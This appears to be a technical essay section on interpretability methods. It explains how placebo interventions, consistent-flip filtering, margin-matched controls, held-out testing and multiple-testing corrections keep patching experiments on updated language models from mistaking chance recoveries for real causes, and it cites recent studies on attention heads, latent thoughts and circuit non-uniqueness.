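Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and always gets 100 wrong. On the other 200, the top two answers are so close that any small disturbance decides between them like a coin toss. If a developer compares two equivalent versions of this model, each of the 200 has a one in four chance of being right in the first version and wrong in the second, so the comparison produces about 50 lost examples and, by the same reasoning, about 50 gained ones.

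A researcher then copies a component from the old version into the new one and reruns the 50 lost examples. The copy changes the scores slightly, so each answer again has an even chance of being right, and about 25 are. The recovery rate is 50%, although the component caused none of the flips, and copying any other component would have given about the same rate.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 50 questions are on the list because the model got them wrong by chance in the second run. On average it gets half of them right, so its score on them tends to move back towards half in another run.

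A recovery rate can therefore count lucky coin tosses as repairs. Suppose the update also damaged component A, which turned 40 of the 700 reliable answers wrong. The list now has 90 lost examples, of which the other 50 are coin tosses. Restoring A repairs the 40 and about 25 of the coin tosses, for a recovery rate of 65 out of 90, or 72%. But the damage to A caused only 40 of the 90 losses, or 44%.

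### Subtracting a placebo

To separate the two, the researcher can repeat the test with a placebo, an intervention that disturbs the model about as much but should not carry the relevant information. In this case, a placebo would repair about 25 of the 90 by luck. The excess recovery of A is its recovery rate minus the placebo's:

$$R_A - R_{\text{placebo}} = \frac{65}{90} - \frac{25}{90} = \frac{40}{90} \approx 44\%$$

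With only 90 examples and one placebo, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 59%. Averaging over several placebos makes it somewhat narrower.

Subtraction gives the right share here because the placebo could never have repaired the 40 answers that A's damage broke. If it could, the difference would be too low. For example, if a placebo repairs any of 100 flips half the time, and a component's information is enough to repair 40, restoring that component repairs those 40 and half of the other 60, or 70 in all. Subtracting the placebo's 50% leaves only 20 points. Dividing that by the 50% that the placebo left unrepaired gives the correct 40%, but only if the placebo's chance repairs are independent of the component's real ones. It is therefore best to report both recovery rates along with the difference.

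### Removing unstable flips

As noted earlier, researchers can run each version several times and keep only the consistent flips. With *k* runs of each version, the expected number of coin tosses left among the losses is

$$\frac{200}{4^k}$$

That is 50 for one run of each version, about 12 for two runs and about 3 for three. All 40 losses caused by A remain.

This works only if the reruns vary the random factors that caused the accidental losses. With greedy decoding in a deterministic engine, every rerun gives the same answers, so all 50 accidental losses would stay on the list, and a patch could still reverse them. In Rane's image classifiers, for instance, reruns changed nothing, but a new calibration set undid many of the changed decisions. The reruns should therefore include small disturbances, such as random noise in the weights, that move the margins about as much as the planned patch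 will.

### Lost, gained and unflipped examples

Combining lost and gained examples in one recovery rate can hide what an intervention does. Each intervention below copies an old component into the new version and is tested on 50 losses and 50 gains:

| Effect of the intervention | Lost examples that become right | Gained examples that become wrong | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses the coins again | 25 | 25 | 50% |
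| Favours right answers | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Undoes much of the update | 40 | 40 | 80% |

The first two have the same combined rate, but the second improves the model. Unlike the second, the third brings back the old version's mistakes along with its right answers. Someone who tested only the losses could not tell the second from the third.

The researcher also needs to count collateral changes among examples that did not flip. In the original case, without any damage to A, both versions get 750 questions right: the 700 reliable ones and 50 coin tosses. A useless patch breaks about 25 of the coin tosses, but the 700 reliable questions were never at risk, so the breakage rate across all 750 controls is only 3.3%. Compared with a recovery rate of 50%, this makes the patch look precisely targeted.

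Matching the controls to the lost examples by the size of their margins in the new version corrects the comparison. The patch's effect on the controls is then as random as its effect on the lost examples, and it breaks half of the controls. Over all 1,000 questions, the patch corrects about 50 wrong answers and breaks about 50 right ones, so accuracy stays at 80%.

Examples matched on margin can still differ in how strongly they respond to a patch. Testing a placebo on the flipped examples helps with this problem, so neither control replaces the other.

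### Random heads and unrelated donors

One kind of placebo test involves patching other components. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) combined this with a control on the donor's content. The models had to infer a rule from three-word patterns. Under the ABA rule, the last word repeats the first, so after "table, river, table", the correct completion of "cloud, spoon" is "cloud". Under the ABB rule, the last word repeats the second.

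Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule on 16.5% of prompts with one example and about 99% of prompts with ten. Wessel patched activations from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts at three groups of attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task. Abstraction heads represent the pattern, induction heads continue it, and retrieval heads fetch the word to output.

The heads might simply have carried the answer word from the donor. To check this, Wessel also patched the induction heads from donors that followed the same rule but had no words in common with the recipient. As a further control, she patched an equal number of random heads from outside the three groups. The table shows accuracy on 200 ABA prompts with one example:

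| Model | No patch | Induction heads, matching words | Induction heads, different words | All three groups | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |

In Llama, changing the donor's words made no difference, which is good evidence that the induction heads carry the rule. In Gemma, donors with different words produced 69% of the gain, so some of the effect probably depends on particular words.

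Patching random heads raised Llama's accuracy by 7 points. Subtracting this reduces the gain from patching all three groups from 35 points to 28. In Gemma, patching random heads lowered accuracy, so the same subtraction increases the gain from 71 points to 78.5. These differences in accuracy don't measure excess recovery, because they subtract any right answers that a patch made wrong from the wrong answers it corrected.

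The donors with different words still carry the rule, so they are not a pure placebo. Wessel came closer to ruling out that patching merely disturbs the model by using prompts that contained no examples. She patched 16 of Gemma's 208 heads from donors that followed either the ABA or the ABB rule. ABA donors raised the share of ABA answers from 1% to 56%, and ABB donors raised the share of ABB answers from 7.5% to 72.5%. The same heads therefore pushed the model towards different answers depending on the donor's content.

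For a lost example, a comparable placebo is the same component's activation from the old version's run on an unrelated question. If this repairs the answer as often as the activation from the matching question does, the repair doesn't depend on what the old version computed for the matching question.

### Amplifying random directions

When the component being tested is part of a vector, the placebo should be random directions instead of random heads. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, used random directions to study models that do some of their reasoning in vectors, called latent thoughts, before they write an answer. Two of the models, Coconut and CODI, feed each thought into the next. A control called pause-as-thought uses learned tokens instead. All were trained from GPT-2 small, with separate copies trained for arithmetic and for following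 chains of relations through a graph.

The researchers found the directions in each thought to which the training loss was most sensitive. They multiplied the part of the thought along those directions by up to 100 and counted the answers that changed. They repeated this with an equal number of random directions.

| Model and task | Multiplied by | Answers changed, sensitive directions | Answers changed, random directions |
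|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought, graphs | 100 | 49.4% | 1.1% |
| Coconut, graphs | 100 | 34.4% | 1.2% |
| Coconut, arithmetic | 25 | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| CODI, arithmetic | 25 | 39.2% | 90.8% |

Without the control, Coconut's 82.3% on arithmetic would look like the strongest result. In fact, amplifying almost any directions by that much changed most of its answers. (The paper calls these percentages flip rates, but they seem to include moves from one wrong answer to another. One model reached nearly 100% on arithmetic with an accuracy of only 31%.)

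The same number of directions can cause different amounts of disturbance. On the graph task, the sensitive directions held about 35% of the length of a pause-as-thought vector, while the same number of random directions would hold about 15%. The larger disturbance may explain some of the 49.4%. The Coconut result is more convincing because the placebo disturbed the thoughts more but changed far fewer answers. There, the sensitive directions held less than 3% of the length, and random ones would hold about 12%.

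When Aswal and colleagues removed the sensitive directions, Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 9.2%, whereas removing random directions left it at 34.6%. Removing the sensitive directions made no difference on graphs. The sensitive directions therefore did matter for arithmetic, even though amplification could not distinguish them from random ones.

### Counting questions, not trials

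These results also show why uncertainty should be calculated by question. On the graph task, multiplying the sensitive directions in pause-as-thought by 5 changed 1.0% of answers, compared with 0.1% for random directions. In the paper's McNemar test, 15 cases favoured the sensitive directions and one went against them, which gives *p* = 0.0005.

The test set had 500 questions, so 1.0% is only five. The published counts add up only if the significance test counted each question three times, presumably once for each of three random sets of directions, so the 15 cases are the same five questions. Counting each question once leaves five in favour and one against, which gives *p* ≈ 0.22. At a multiplier of 100, the difference is so large that repeated counting doesn't affect the conclusion.

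The same applies when one document contains many decisions. Saha Roy examined 3,855 choices between similar diagnosis codes, but averaged the effects within each hospital summary before comparing summaries.

### Choosing components on separate examples

Selection can also make components look better than they are. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 50 accidental losses. Each irrelevant head repairs 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the heads' results are independent, the best of them will repair about 34, a recovery rate of 68%. On 50 new losses, that head will probably repair only about 25.

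Testing the chosen head on new flips removes this advantage, as long as they come from different questions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built this separation into *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that search for components. Users search on a training set and tune their settings on a validation set, and the organisers score the result on a private test set. In the task of choosing between John and Mary, the private test set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data.

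Saha Roy chose heads on one set of legal documents and programming tasks and tested them on another. In the new set, the chosen heads restored more of the model's preference for its original choice than the same number of random heads did. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the difference was 0.43 for legal documents and 0.35 for programming tasks.

Testing on new flips does not remove regression to the mean, because those examples were also selected only because they flipped. Intervening on an irrelevant head will still repair half of the accidental flips, so the test also needs a placebo.

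If there are too few flipped examples to split, the researcher can correct for the number of components instead. If an irrelevant head has a 50% chance of repairing each example, it has a 0.8% chance of repairing at least 34 of 50, which looks significant for one head. Among 144 such heads, about one should do so by luck. Counting an example as repaired if any of 32 layers repairs it creates the same problem.

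Wessel handled this with a permutation test. Each head had a score from every pair of prompts. If a head had no effect, its scores would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so she reversed the signs of the scores from randomly chosen pairs and recalculated every head's average. She did this 5,000 times and recorded the largest average each time. A head counted as significant only if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima.

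Correcting for multiple tests removes chance findings but not real effects that are irrelevant to the question. Saha Roy ran the usual search at places in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, with a random letter as the supposed answer. After a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the results, the search still flagged 591 of 1,600 heads. These heads apparently affect token scores almost anywhere. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's average effect at such places from its effect on real decisions. In a check that compared one half of these places with the other, no false discoveries remained.

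A researcher can also make a result look better by trying several scores, thresholds or placebos and reporting the most favourable. Fixing these choices in advance prevents this and makes failures visible. For example, Gupta and colleagues set a rule for specificity, and their middle layers failed it. Saha Roy registered a test of whether a new training method made decisions depend more on the evidence in a document, and reported no improvement. A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one, so the other controls are still needed.

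### Several explanations for the same flip

More than one component can pass all these tests. When a flip needs faults in both A and B, as in the earlier example, repairing either one can beat its placebo, work on new questions and cause few collateral changes. Both faults are real causes of the flip, so more data will not narrow them down to one.

How common this is in real networks is still unknown. The clearest results, reported in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), come from networks small enough for the researchers to list every possible explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and found several circuits (sets of connected components) that reproduced the same behaviour. One circuit could also have several interpretations.

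Those networks are tiny, but larger ones show related problems. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method that guarantees stability under limited changes. This matters for flips because the list of flipped examples changes with a new seed or batch size.

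Separately trained models can also be equally accurate but have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that all learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units that carried this information at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

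The smallest set of components that repairs a flip may not be unique. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a circuit from which no single part can be removed from one that is the smallest possible. Suppose component A can repair a flip alone, while B and C can repair it only together. Neither set can lose a component and still repair the flip, but only A is the smallest. If B could also repair the flip alone, A and B would tie for smallest.

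Further interventions can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a network in which A and B can each produce the right output. An explanation that includes A, B or both can reproduce that output, but only one that includes both also predicts what happens when a researcher intervenes on A or B separately. The paper cautions that finding a sufficient set of interventions is still an open problem for larger networks, where the redundant routes may depend on the input.

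*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that every network has a unique underlying explanation, which gives the same outputs as the model and also follows the same steps. On this view, several circuits can pass a test of outputs even though only one explanation describes the actual computation. This is compatible with the results from small networks, but it doesn't provide a way to find that explanation from a limited set of experiments.

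*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a practical alternative, in which researchers ask only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or allow them to change it. That may be enough for a developer who wants the lost answers back, since either A or B will do. But to test the claim that A alone caused the losses, the researcher also has to patch in the other direction, putting the faulty components into the old version.
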